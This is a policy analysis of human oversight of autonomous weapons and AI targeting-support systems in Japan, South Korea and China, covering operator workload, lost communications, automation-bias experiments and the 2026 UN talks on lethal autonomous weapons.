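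Suppose a drone that requests permission to fire stops searching until it gets an answer. With one operator, the system settles into a state where about forty of the sixty drones are waiting and only about twenty are searching. Each request takes roughly 20 minutes, including its review, and the landing craft may reach the beach in that time. A commander who sees this will want either more operators or fewer requests for permission.

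Letting the drones fire removes the delay but allows mistaken attacks to go ahead. Suppose one request in twenty is a mistake, such as a fishing boat the software has labelled a landing craft. Sixty drones send 360 requests an hour, of which 18 are mistaken. An operator who reviews a third of them at random and judges each one correctly stops six mistaken attacks on average. The other twelve go ahead, even though a human is "on the loop" throughout. The operator could catch more by first checking the requests the software is least sure about, but would miss the errors about which the software is confident.

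A force can also reduce the operators' work by lowering λ, the rate of requests, or r, the time each review takes. It can lower λ by flying fewer drones, limiting them to one kind of target, or letting one approval cover a whole group of landing craft that an officer has already identified. These measures still let operators review each request carefully. If the force instead cuts reviews from 30 seconds to 10, λ × r falls to 1 and a single operator appears to be enough. Better pictures and maps might save some of that time, but the quickest way to save the rest is to review less carefully, and the records would still show that a person approved every request.

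Claims about how many machines one person can handle therefore need care. Janes (2025) reported that a customer of MARSS, which makes command software, had one operator overseeing ten aerial drones in tests that August. If those drones requested permission to fire as often as the sixty in the example, the operator would be busy half the time. That may be manageable, but the tests are weak evidence for it, because the drones were flying automatically and watching ten aircraft follow their routes is easier than judging ten attacks. The same doubt applies to Hanwha's fighting vehicles, whose success depends on solving this "one to many" problem, according to Calibre Defence's *Hanwha's plan for MUM-T with heavy autonomous vehicles* (2026). At the SGR-A1's reported ratio of two people to a gun, sixty machines would need 120 people, which an army buying machines because it is running out of conscripts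 is unlikely to accept.

Some weapons must fire too quickly for a person to review the decision. Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets and missiles just before they hit a tank, have a fraction of a second to react. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system needing 0.3 seconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is fired from at least 400 metres away. All 17 models that SIPRI examined complete the whole process by themselves, and China and South Korea appear among the countries that have developed or acquired vehicles with such systems. The crew gives permission to fire when it switches the system on. That is reasonable when the target is always a projectile, although fragments can hit people nearby. It does not justify doing the same with a drone that searches for vehicles to attack.

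### When the enemy cuts the link

Everything so far assumes that the weapon and its operator can communicate. Unlike drones and boats, sentry guns can be connected by cable, which an enemy cannot jam from a distance. The Super aEgis II used a network cable at the demonstration in Daejeon, and its specification lists a wired connection as standard. An owner can therefore require approval without worrying that jamming will stop the gun from firing in battle.

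Baek and Bae expect enemies to try hard to disrupt and deceive the networks that link South Korea's uncrewed systems. They say the people who have to judge must be able to see what the machine senses and send back their decision. Na and Kim (2024), in *유･무인복합체계(MUM-T) 발전방향에 대한 소고*, likewise ask for communications that can share images in any battlefield conditions, though no radio system can guarantee this.

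Baek and Bae discuss low-orbit satellites as one remedy, giving their average delay as 0.025 seconds, compared with half a second for the high-orbit satellites the army uses now. For approving attacks, a second route for the signal is more useful than the added speed, since half a second hardly matters beside a 30-second review. Another remedy is a network that the machines form among themselves when the main one fails, but it carries less data. A weak link might seem to work because it still carries the word "warship" and the operator's "yes", while dropping the picture on which the operator should base that answer.

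If the link fails completely, the drone must either hold fire or act alone. Holding fire keeps people in control, but an enemy who knows about it can disarm the whole force with a jammer, which may cost far less than the drones. Acting alone removes that incentive to jam the link, but it lets the enemy decide when human control ends, which may be while a ferry is crossing the drones' path.

Designers have several options for a drone that loses its link to its operator. It can fly home, circle until the link returns, or destroy itself after a set time. It can also continue, but only against targets that an operator approved before the link failed, or only within an area and period that a commander set. In the last case, the drone still acts alone, and the information behind the commander's permission may be out of date. A fishing boat travelling at 10 knots covers about 6 km in 20 minutes,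 so an area of sea that was empty when the commander checked it may not be empty when the drone attacks.

Existing designs tend to stop or withdraw an uncrewed vehicle when it loses contact with its operator. SIPRI found signs that Trophy, an Israeli active protection system, shuts down if it loses contact with its operator while mounted on an uncrewed vehicle. According to Yang in Asia Economy, a South Korean project to drive tanks and artillery by remote control included an automatic return function, apparently for when communications fail. Research is moving towards systems that continue their missions instead. *A study on AI-based dynamic intelligent mission and collaboration architecture for MUMT* (2026) presents software that regroups crewed and uncrewed units and reassigns their tasks when communications degrade or a machine is damaged. In simulations, it completed more missions than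 two alternative methods. The study does not address who may fire.

Japan's Defence AI Vision addresses lost communications more directly than the other official texts, and promises to consider other ways of continuing a mission. The limits that Japan's diplomats recommend would at least restrict a drone that had lost contact. Under China's 2022 paper, such a drone would not count as acceptable, because nobody could suspend its operation. South Korea's defence AI bill could require the drone to hold fire if legislators pass the bill and the ministry interprets it strictly.

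These texts leave people at lower levels to decide whether a drone that loses its signal should hold fire or act on its own. The drone's software will respond in some way even if no minister has considered the question, so a contractor may end up making the decision unless the military customer specifies the response.

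## What people decide when AI recommends the targets

An operator who approves every shot may still have little influence over what a force attacks if software has already found the targets, ranked them and proposed how to strike them. Decision support systems do this at headquarters, often long before anyone fires. Japan, South Korea and China are building such systems. Most of the three governments' rules on autonomous weapons do not cover them, because a person still gives the order.

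### From sensor data to a proposed strike

The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. US forces have relied on it in the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, stresses that algorithms do not turn raw data into an approved target by themselves. Maven brings data from many sources on to one dashboard, where staff use separate tools for separate tasks. A typical sequence runs as follows:

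1. Fusion. Software combines satellite images, radar tracks, drone video and other reports, so that two sightings of one vehicle become a single entry.
2. Detection. An image-recognition model marks objects of interest and labels them.
3. Ranking. Another model estimates which objects matter most. Japan's Defense Science and Technology Board describes an American product, Lattice, that also predicts the enemy's intentions and an operation's chance of success.
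4. Proposal. Software matches targets with weapons, estimates the harm to civilians and offers courses of action.
5. Approval. A person accepts, changes or rejects a proposal.
6. Tasking. The system sends the order to a unit, and later helps to assess the damage.

People at one step can mistake an error from the previous step for a fact. In an invented example, software searches 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers and the rest are lorries and buses. It correctly identifies 90 per cent of the launchers and 99 per cent of the other vehicles. It therefore marks 45 launchers and about 100 lorries and buses as launchers, so more than two-thirds of the vehicles it marks are not launchers.

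The staff could make the software stricter. If it then mistook only one ordinary vehicle in a thousand for a launcher but found only 60 per cent of the launchers, it would mark 30 launchers and about 10 other vehicles, and miss 20 launchers. Whoever chooses between these settings has more influence over who is attacked than an officer who approves one strike. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) discuss a case of this kind in *What is Human in Judgment?* Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that searched databases for suspected combatants in Gaza, claimed that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this claim was probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept.

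Rules on autonomous weapons usually don't cover programs that recommend targets to a headquarters, because the program doesn't engage targets itself and a person still orders the attack. The legal duty to verify targets applies whether an analyst or a program proposed them.

### Japan and the pace of American decisions

Japan's defence ministry released its analysis of the Iran war on 4 September 2026. According to Jiji Press, the ministry found that American forces were using AI to select targets and means of attack, which sped up their decisions and drastically improved their efficiency. An official warned that Japan and the United States would struggle to cooperate if the Self-Defense Forces could not keep up. The ministry wanted to make maximum use of AI "while maintaining human involvement".

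The speed of the attacks is a poor measure of whether they achieved anything. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, yet Iran was still hitting American forces in the region almost nine months later. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

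The official's point about the alliance does not depend on who is winning in Iran. If American staff sent a list of targets every few minutes and their Japanese colleagues needed hours to examine each list, the Japanese could either refuse to take part or accept targets they had not checked. Their own software might let them check more. This is a better argument for Japanese command software than the number of targets struck in Iran, but it supports buying tools that check proposed targets as much as tools that propose them.

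Japan's main project is new command software for joint operations, which the Joint Staff and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries started designing in fiscal 2024 as part of the country's long-range strike programme. Japan's Defense Science and Technology Board reported that the forces plan to start using the software around March 2027, at the end of fiscal 2026, and that each service would then test it. The board wants domestic software that analyses a situation and proposes actions, and it urges the forces to check whether decisions made with AI support were sound.

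Hinata-Yamaguchi lists target detection and help with threat assessment among the ministry's planned uses of AI, and calls progress so far modest. The Japanese software will therefore probably detect and recommend. Nothing public suggests that it will issue orders, and the ministry rejected command by machine judgement in the Defence AI Vision. But the board admires how Lattice sends a decision directly to the weapons. In such a system, an officer who clicks "accept" has given the order, and nobody further down the line has to repeat it or gets a chance to question it.

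### South Korea's battle assistants

At a conference it held on military AI on 29 August 2025, South Korea's defence ministry announced plans for two AI assistants. Asia Business Daily's *"AI Policy and Battle Assistants" to Be Introduced* reports that, in the medium to long term, an "AI policy assistant" would support the minister's decisions and an "AI Battle Assistant" would support commanders on the battlefield. The battle assistant's stated purpose is to recommend, but the ministry described no design or safeguards, so the assistant might summarise reports, suggest manoeuvres or choose targets.

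The upgraded allied command network and the single command system for drones are more concrete projects, but the ministry has not announced that either will order an attack by itself.

The war in Iran has strengthened the demand for speed in South Korea too. *미국-이란 전쟁 분석* (Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, 2026) recommended fielding a Korean version of JADC2 early. JADC2 is the American plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the services in one network. The paper called the war the first in which AI coordinated a whole kill chain in seconds and minutes, but also noted that American forces had tolerated some errors and that civilians were harmed as a result. Yang Uk of the Asan Institute wrote in *이란 전쟁이 韓 국방에 던진 질문은* (2026) that war is coming to depend less on the performance of tanks, aircraft and ships and more on the speed of decisions.

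An error rate that a commander accepts during an air campaign may be far too high for South Korea's Kill Chain, where a single false target could start a war. Planners who adopt American methods will need a separate error threshold for use before hostilities begin, and the ministry has not published one.

### China's command software and language models

The Intelligent Precision Strike System, from the state-owned arms maker Norinco, is the Chinese product that comes closest to giving orders. According to Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle*, in a PLA exercise it sent out drones, used their data to model the battlefield, tracked targets, planned strikes and distributed firing information. In a company video at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, it did almost everything automatically except give the commands to fire.

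A sales video is weak evidence of how the system performs, but it does show that Norinco chose to advertise the human command to fire. The person giving that command would be in the loop for each engagement, but would receive a finished plan after the drones were in position and the guns had their data. At that point, it would be easier to agree, which takes one word, than to refuse and undo work that several units had already started.

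Other Chinese systems give advice. Defense One reports that a laboratory at the engineering university of the paramilitary People's Armed Police developed Aiwu LLM+, which uses language models to plan tasks inside command systems. U-Tenet, a technology company, offers Tianji, a "decision-making brain" for planning operations and analysing intelligence. The PLA also has a wargaming program called War Skull, but it is uncertain how well its lessons apply to real combat.

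Procurement records suggest wide demand in the PLA for technology related to command, intelligence and targeting. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Georgetown researchers Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), examined thousands of requests for such technology that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, including requests for decision support systems and software for combining data. The researchers recommend continued monitoring to catch early signs of operational deployment. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, they think the PLA's interest comes partly from doubts about its own chain of command.

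Since early 2025, much of the attention has been on language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Recorded Future (2025), a security research company, judged that the PLA was likely using them for intelligence work, but based this on a contractor's claim to have supplied such a model. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes plans to use DeepSeek throughout the PLA's command and surveillance network. Some powerful institutions support these plans, while others remain sceptical.

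Army Recognition's *Chinese army adopts DeepSeek to integrate AI into battlefield operations* repeats a claim from Chinese academic work that software assessed 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds. A commander could read perhaps five of them and would have to trust the program's reasons for discarding the rest. A language model makes this reliance harder to notice because it can write a persuasive explanation for almost any recommendation, even if it reached that recommendation for other reasons.

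| System | Detects | Recommends | Orders | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's joint command software | Probably | Probably | No public sign | Due in service around March 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Battle Assistant | Not known | Yes | No public sign | Planned |
| Upgraded allied network in South Korea | Analyses the situation | Yes | No public sign | Due in 2029 |
| Norinco's strike system | Yes | Yes | Dispatches drones and assigns strikes; a person commands fire | Shown in a PLA exercise |
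| Aiwu LLM+ | Not known | Yes, by planning tasks | No public sign | Developed; use unclear |
| DeepSeek models in the PLA | Helps to analyse reports | Probably | No public sign | Likely in use for intelligence |

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examines 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Many of the specialists who wrote them feared that untrustworthy systems could kill civilians, hit friendly forces or escalate a war, and some complained that the PLA's standards and testing were not rigorous enough. The articles predate the DeepSeek models, which are harder to test than an image classifier because they can give an unlimited range of answers.

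### What the experiments found

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. Both have led to deaths. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries killed three people in two accidents after their automated systems misidentified aircraft. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) partly blame the crews' habit of defaulting to automatic settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

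Horowitz and Kahn tested roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including Japan, South Korea and China. The Chinese sample was urban only. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed ones, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received advice from a supposed AI program or human analyst, and could then change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

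People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time, and more often in the harder rounds. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice varied with a combined measure of people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. It was 20 per cent for those who scored lowest, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those who scored highest. This suggests that a short introductory course could lead officers to trust AI more without making them more careful.

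But a person who switches to the right answer has used the advice well, so switching does not always mean automation bias. The experiment included Japanese, South Korean and Chinese participants, but the researchers adjusted for differences between countries instead of reporting a separate result for each. It therefore does not show whether these participants trust machines more or less than Americans do. The participants were members of the public, not officers.

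Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Looking only at the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer for themselves, they reported these results:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
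| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The headline percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they count rounds in which the AI was right. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 rounds with advice. The 516 in the table must therefore be nearly all of these, and the advice was wrong in about half of them. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for other differences, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. These are better estimates of the danger, and they are twice the headline figures.

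The 44 per cent figure is more doubtful. Kahn and colleagues treat it as rejection of good advice and conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. But if the table includes nearly every round, it also includes those in which the advice was correct and the participant had already given the same answer, so had nothing to change. Some cadets surely did reject correct advice, but the figure is much too high to measure distrust.

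The comparison still favours the cadets, which may be because of their military education or because they were better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but it could also reflect that the cadets had volunteered, or that the public gained three years' experience with chatbots between the two surveys.

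Cadets changed their answers after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from a source described as thoroughly tested, compared with 4.6 per cent for one still in testing. The "tested" source was no more accurate, so the label alone nearly doubled its influence. Kahn and colleagues see this as sensible trust in testing, but the label is only as reliable as the testing behind it, which some of the Chinese specialists doubted.

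The experiment probably understates the problem at a headquarters in other ways. Participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a targeting officer usually starts with the machine's label on the screen. They completed ten rounds rather than working a 12-hour shift. They also could not make errors of omission, such as failing to notice a school the software had not marked. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so better software may get less scrutiny. No comparable experiment on serving Japanese, South Korean or Chinese officers seems to have been published.

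On the first day of the Iran war, an American Tomahawk missile destroyed a primary school in the city of Minab. According to セキュリティ対策Lab's *米軍、AIの標的選定ミスでイランの小学校を攻撃* (2026), a Japanese security site's summary of press reports, 123 children died, and an internal Pentagon inquiry found that excessive reliance on Maven was one of several faults. The inquiry reportedly also found outdated target information, shortened reviews and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. This account is second-hand and doesn't show how much each fault contributed. If it is right, an officer who trusted the software less might still have approved the strike, because the old information would have looked just as convincing in a human analyst's report.

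### Safeguards that someone could check

Japan's official safeguards are the most specific of the three countries'. They include training, visible sources where possible, and a rule against accepting the AI's proposals uncritically. South Korea wants its personnel to be able to trace what a system produces, and China objects to AI that "excessively" affects decisions on war.

An inspector could check some of these at a desk, such as whether the screen shows the date of the latest image of a building and whether the records allow someone to trace a target back to its source. Training hours are also easy to count, but the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found suggests that they may not produce better judgement. Nobody can measure "excessively", and a log that records only the approval does not show whether an officer accepted a proposal "uncritically".

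A force could measure how often its officers accept false targets by planting some in exercises, as trainers already do with other kinds of alarm. The test needs to be large, because an officer who accepts one in seven false targets would still have about a 5 per cent chance of rejecting all the false targets in a test of 20. Several hundred planted targets across a whole headquarters would give a useful rate, which the ministry could publish without revealing any real target.

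The experiments also suggest a safeguard that none of the three governments has announced. Officers could record their own assessment of a picture before seeing the software's label. The log would then show how often they disagreed with the software and whether they then deferred to it. This takes time, and it wouldn't help when the officer and the software rely on the same old photograph. To address that problem, the system could withhold a building as a target until someone has confirmed its current use from a recent source.

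### Whether faster advice leaves more time to judge

Supporters of these systems argue that software does the slow work of collecting and sorting information, so commanders can spend their time on judgement. Some evidence supports the first part of this argument. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war.

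Whether the second half follows depends on how many more targets the force takes on. Suppose an officer works ten hours and completes ten targets, each taking 50 minutes to prepare and 10 to judge. Software then cuts preparation to five minutes per target.

| Targets in ten hours | Total minutes for each | Minutes left to judge each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 55 |
| 40 | 15 | 10 |
| 60 | 10 | 5 |
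| 100 | 6 | 1 |

If the number of targets stays at ten, the officer has more than five times as long to think. With 40 targets, the officer has the original ten minutes again, and with 100, approval is a formality. The software is the same in every row, so both sides of the argument can be right. The evidence that matters is how commanders use the time they save.

American forces seem to have used AI to attack more targets in Iran. They struck 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), or one every 86 seconds. That rate does not show how long people spent reviewing each target, because many people worked in parallel and planners had presumably prepared much of the list before the war. The later total is harder to explain that way. Noah Sylvia, a researcher quoted in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), said the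 faster tempo put commanders under more pressure to create targets quickly. Feldstein likewise told O'Connor that forces mainly use these systems to generate as many potential targets as possible.

A naval column that Japan's Ministry of Defense published in March 2026 argues that precise weapons and better information made the fighting in Iran denser by widening the range of things that could be attacked. After the Cold War, air forces had expected these advantages to let them win with fewer strikes. Better software probably also makes fighting denser, since targets that once took too much effort to find become worth attacking.

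Commanders do not always control the number of targets or the pace. If a landing force approaches the Japanese coast or North Korea fires 50 missiles, a headquarters that insisted on ten minutes for each target would respond too slowly to defend anyone. But most of the danger to civilians from decision support comes from long lists of buildings, depots and suspected headquarters that an attacker does not have to strike immediately. A force could set a minimum review time and a maximum number of targets per reviewer for these lists and lose very little, because fixed sites can be reviewed for longer without disappearing, as the school in Minab could have been.

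## What the three governments have accepted internationally

Until the last day of UN talks in September 2026, the draft text before Japan, South Korea and China required people to review the targets that AI selects. The United States and Russia forced its removal, according to a Washington Post report cited in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The three Asian governments accepted the text without this requirement. The text would not have bound them even with it, because the group that wrote it can only make recommendations.

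All three governments have promised other countries more than once that people will stay responsible for the use of force, but none has accepted a treaty obligation specific to autonomous weapons or military AI.

### Who has accepted what

A treaty binds the states that consent to it. A General Assembly resolution on weapons is only a recommendation, though a vote for it shows what a government favours. A consensus report contains wording that no delegation was willing to block. A state that endorses a political declaration takes on no legal duty and can abandon the commitment at any time.

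The weaker texts can still affect domestic policy. Japanese diplomats wrote a paper for the UN, and the country's defence ministry turned part of it into a test that can end a weapon project.

| Text | Japan | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW guiding principles, 2019 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
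| Call to action, The Hague summit, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul summit, 2024 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Outcome document, A Coruña summit, 2026 | Not confirmed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| General Assembly resolutions on LAWS, 2023, 2024 and 2025 | For all three | For all three | Abstained on all three |
| GGE report, September 2026 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |

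The eleven guiding principles of 2019 were the first text on autonomous weapons that all three governments accepted. One principle is that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". Another allows people and machines to interact in various ways and at various stages of a weapon's life, so long as the weapon's use complies with the law. A commander who approves a three-week patrol by an autonomous weapon and then leaves it unsupervised could arguably satisfy both.

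The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. States that endorse it agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses of AI, that training should reduce automation bias, and that forces should be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Japan's later guideline and its Defence AI Vision include similar versions of most of these measures. South Korea has endorsed the same measures but has not published an order to carry them out.

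The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first summit on military AI in The Hague in February 2023. China endorsed its call to action, which calls for human oversight and acknowledges that people have limited time and capacity to provide it. The hosts of the 2024 summit in Seoul wanted something more specific, and the Blueprint for Action called for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on judgement and control over the use of force. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only about 35 of some 85 governments endorsed the outcome, and China and the United States did not.

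The Blueprint's wording on conventional weapons does not easily explain China's absence, since "appropriate human involvement" is a weaker demand than the "human control" in China's own papers. China may prefer texts it helped write in the UN to texts that American allies drafted elsewhere. The Blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons, which the call to action lacked, may have mattered more.

China has avoided siding with either camp on the General Assembly's three resolutions. The first, in December 2023, asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and Japan and South Korea both submitted papers in response in May 2024. Russia voted against all three resolutions. The United States also voted against the 2025 resolution, but Japan and South Korea still voted in favour, so neither simply follows its American ally on this subject.

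In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a further resolution. According to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews, 163 states used it to call for the negotiation of an instrument. The total does not show how Japan, South Korea or China voted. Their earlier votes suggest that two voted in favour and one abstained, but those votes are an imperfect guide because a call to negotiate is a stronger demand than a request for views.

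### The text of September 2026

The GGE worked on its report for 30 days of formal meetings over three years, and adopted it by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. Three days later the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it to the committee preparing the November conference. The automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, contains errors, but it shows how governments understood what they had just agreed.

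According to in den Bosch, the report has five parts. The first characterises LAWS. The second affirms that IHL applies to them and sets out related prohibitions and regulations. The third requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and specifies how people exercise them. The fourth lists measures to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances "can be understood". The fifth covers responsibility and accountability.

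The part on control is the most important for these three countries, and its wording may have changed. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", in which "human" naturally describes both nouns. The American delegate and In den Bosch both referred instead to "control and human judgment". In that order, "human" describes only the judgment, and a government could argue that limits built into the software provide the control. Italy and France still spoke of people exercising control, so perhaps most delegations see no difference. The transcript is also machine-made, which makes it weak evidence of exact wording. But the United States has objected to "human control" for years, and it praised these paragraphs warmly.

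Italy added that people exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". A sailor who approves each shot exercises control directly, while "indirectly" could cover the commander of a loitering munition that has lost its radio link. If so, the report allows an arrangement that China's 2022 paper does not class as acceptable. China did not explain to the committee how it reconciles the report with its paper.

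South Korea has more to reconcile, because it told the UN in 2024 that human involvement is "not necessarily a requirement" for complying with IHL and has now joined a consensus on human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) summarises that consensus as affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. South Korea could say that the word "indirectly" makes the two positions compatible, since somebody always decides to launch. It could also say that it accepted the elements without prejudice to later talks, which is how the GGE itself put them forward. Even so, if South Korea repeated its 2024 statement in Geneva today, it would have to explain it to 127 other parties.

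### What the text lost, and who removed it

The Washington Post based its account on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. Xinhua, relaying that account, reports that the decisive session took place with UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the size of other delegations, and rewrote passages faster than small delegations could follow. They removed from the text the human review of targets before a strike, the requirement that systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, and the reference to ethics.

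Human Rights Watch adds that the final text no longer mentions explainability, traceability, or the design and development of weapons, and that it covers only IHL, whereas the draft covered international law as a whole. The requirement that a weapon's effects "can be understood" may partly make up for the deleted words, but it is vaguer. An engineer can measure how reliably a classifier identifies warships, but has no obvious way to measure whether a weapon's effects can be understood.

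The three governments' policies already include several of the deleted ideas. Japan wants weapons to have predictable effects and reviews them during design, South Korea wants AI output to be explainable and traceable, and China wants acceptable autonomous weapons to be "reliable".

So each government accepted an international report that is less strict, on at least one point, than the rules it says it sets for itself. This is normal for a consensus document and does not weaken any national rule. But nothing in the report would prevent a future minister from relaxing one of those rules.

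Neither account names Japan, South Korea or China among the states that demanded the cuts. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", which does not rule out others. None of the three told the committee in its 8 September statement what it had tried to add or remove. South Korea mentioned "differing views on a number of critical issues" without naming any. By contrast, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice.

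The cuts also matter to Japan and South Korea because of their alliances with the United States. The Pentagon is revising its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 set a 90-day deadline for the revision, but the Pentagon had not published the new version by late September. According to Xinhua's summary, parts of the 2023 directive resemble what the American delegation removed in Geneva, including the reliance on human judgment to check autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. If the revision drops those parts too, Japanese and South Korean officers would work with American forces whose public rules are looser than their own governments assumed when planning for joint operations.

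### Two more years

The GGE asked the November conference to endorse its elements and to decide how the work should continue. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to go straight to negotiating a set of rules. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that had supported negotiations by then, 70 of them parties to the convention. Those 70 were a majority of the parties, but the conference needed consensus.

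On 20 November the talks ran past their deadline, finishing early the next morning. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report, described Russia and some other countries as dragging their feet while negotiators considered a non-binding deal. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The group of experts will develop the text and then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

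This goes further than the previous mandate, which asked only for "elements of an instrument", but it postpones the question that most divided the parties. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding agreement was "still open" and called the result a glass half full or half empty. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, which campaigns on international law, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

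Both descriptions are fair. A group that must produce an instrument will have to settle points it could leave vague in a list of elements. But any state can refuse the result in 2028, and a government that dislikes a clause may find it easier to insist on a non-binding form than to argue against the clause openly.

Some of the issues still unresolved in Geneva are also gaps in Japan's and South Korea's own rules. France told the September meeting that the report still lacked provisions on legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on how far a system can change its own mission parameters, testing, and how to make accountability work. Japan has published no clear rule for a classifier that a unit retrains after delivery, and South Korea has published none for a drone that takes over another drone's task. If the Geneva talks produce good provisions on these points, both defence ministries could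 copy them.

The United States and India proposed that states tell each other how they apply the rules at home. The American proposal was for voluntary exchanges, which may be one of the more useful ideas for human control, even if they seem weak compared with a treaty. Whether a person must approve each shot can depend on a software setting that an inspector would not see from outside. Japan could describe the questions its review panels ask and how many projects they have turned down, without revealing any weapon's details. China would find it harder to take part because it would have to disclose something about rules it now keeps secret.

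### Binding rules, effective rules and ripe conditions

The three governments differ to some extent on the form an agreement should take, with Japan and South Korea opposed to binding rules and China ready for a protocol. This division does not cover what the agreement would contain.

Japan had shown the same reluctance at the previous review conference, in December 2021, when it, the United States and others blocked progress towards legally binding measures, The Japan Times (2021) reported. A few months later Japan and South Korea joined Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States in a proposal to the GGE, according to Stop Killer Robots' account of a session that Russia had largely stalled. The proposal's title referred to "principles and good practices", and the same six governments followed it with the draft articles of 2023.

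On 7 September 2026, Japan's ambassador said that Japan attaches "particular importance" to norms that are "both universal and effective", and wants rules that can command consensus among all 128 parties, "including major players" (Ichikawa, 2026, *Statement delivered by Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko*). The ambassador argued that consensus would help to make the rules effective. South Korea took a similar position the next day. It wanted every major state in the process and warned that separate negotiations elsewhere would fragment the effort.

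The argument for universality is that a treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict Japan and South Korea but do little for them if China, Russia and North Korea stayed out of it or ignored it. But requiring universality lets the least willing state control the text, and such states used that control at the September session.

Japan has not always insisted on universal rules. It joined the conventions banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and Ichikawa promised support for both in the same statement. Governments negotiated them outside the CCW because they could not get strong enough rules inside it, and China, Russia, the United States and South Korea have joined neither. The mine ban had been in force for a quarter of a century when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states came to fear a Russian attack and left it. Japan could cite their withdrawal as fair evidence that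 such treaties may not last, but it is a less convincing reason never to try negotiating one.

China says states should negotiate a legally binding instrument "when conditions are ripe". It has never said what those conditions are, so it can support a treaty in principle indefinitely without having to sign one. In September it told the committee only that it supported the continuous development of rules within the convention and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate". China, Japan and South Korea did not use the word "binding" in their statements that day.

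Even if the conditions for a binding protocol were met, a protocol using China's five-trait test would not cover an indiscriminate munition that does not learn. A non-binding declaration on Japan's terms would condemn that munition, but nobody could enforce it, so either instrument would give civilians little protection from the weapon.

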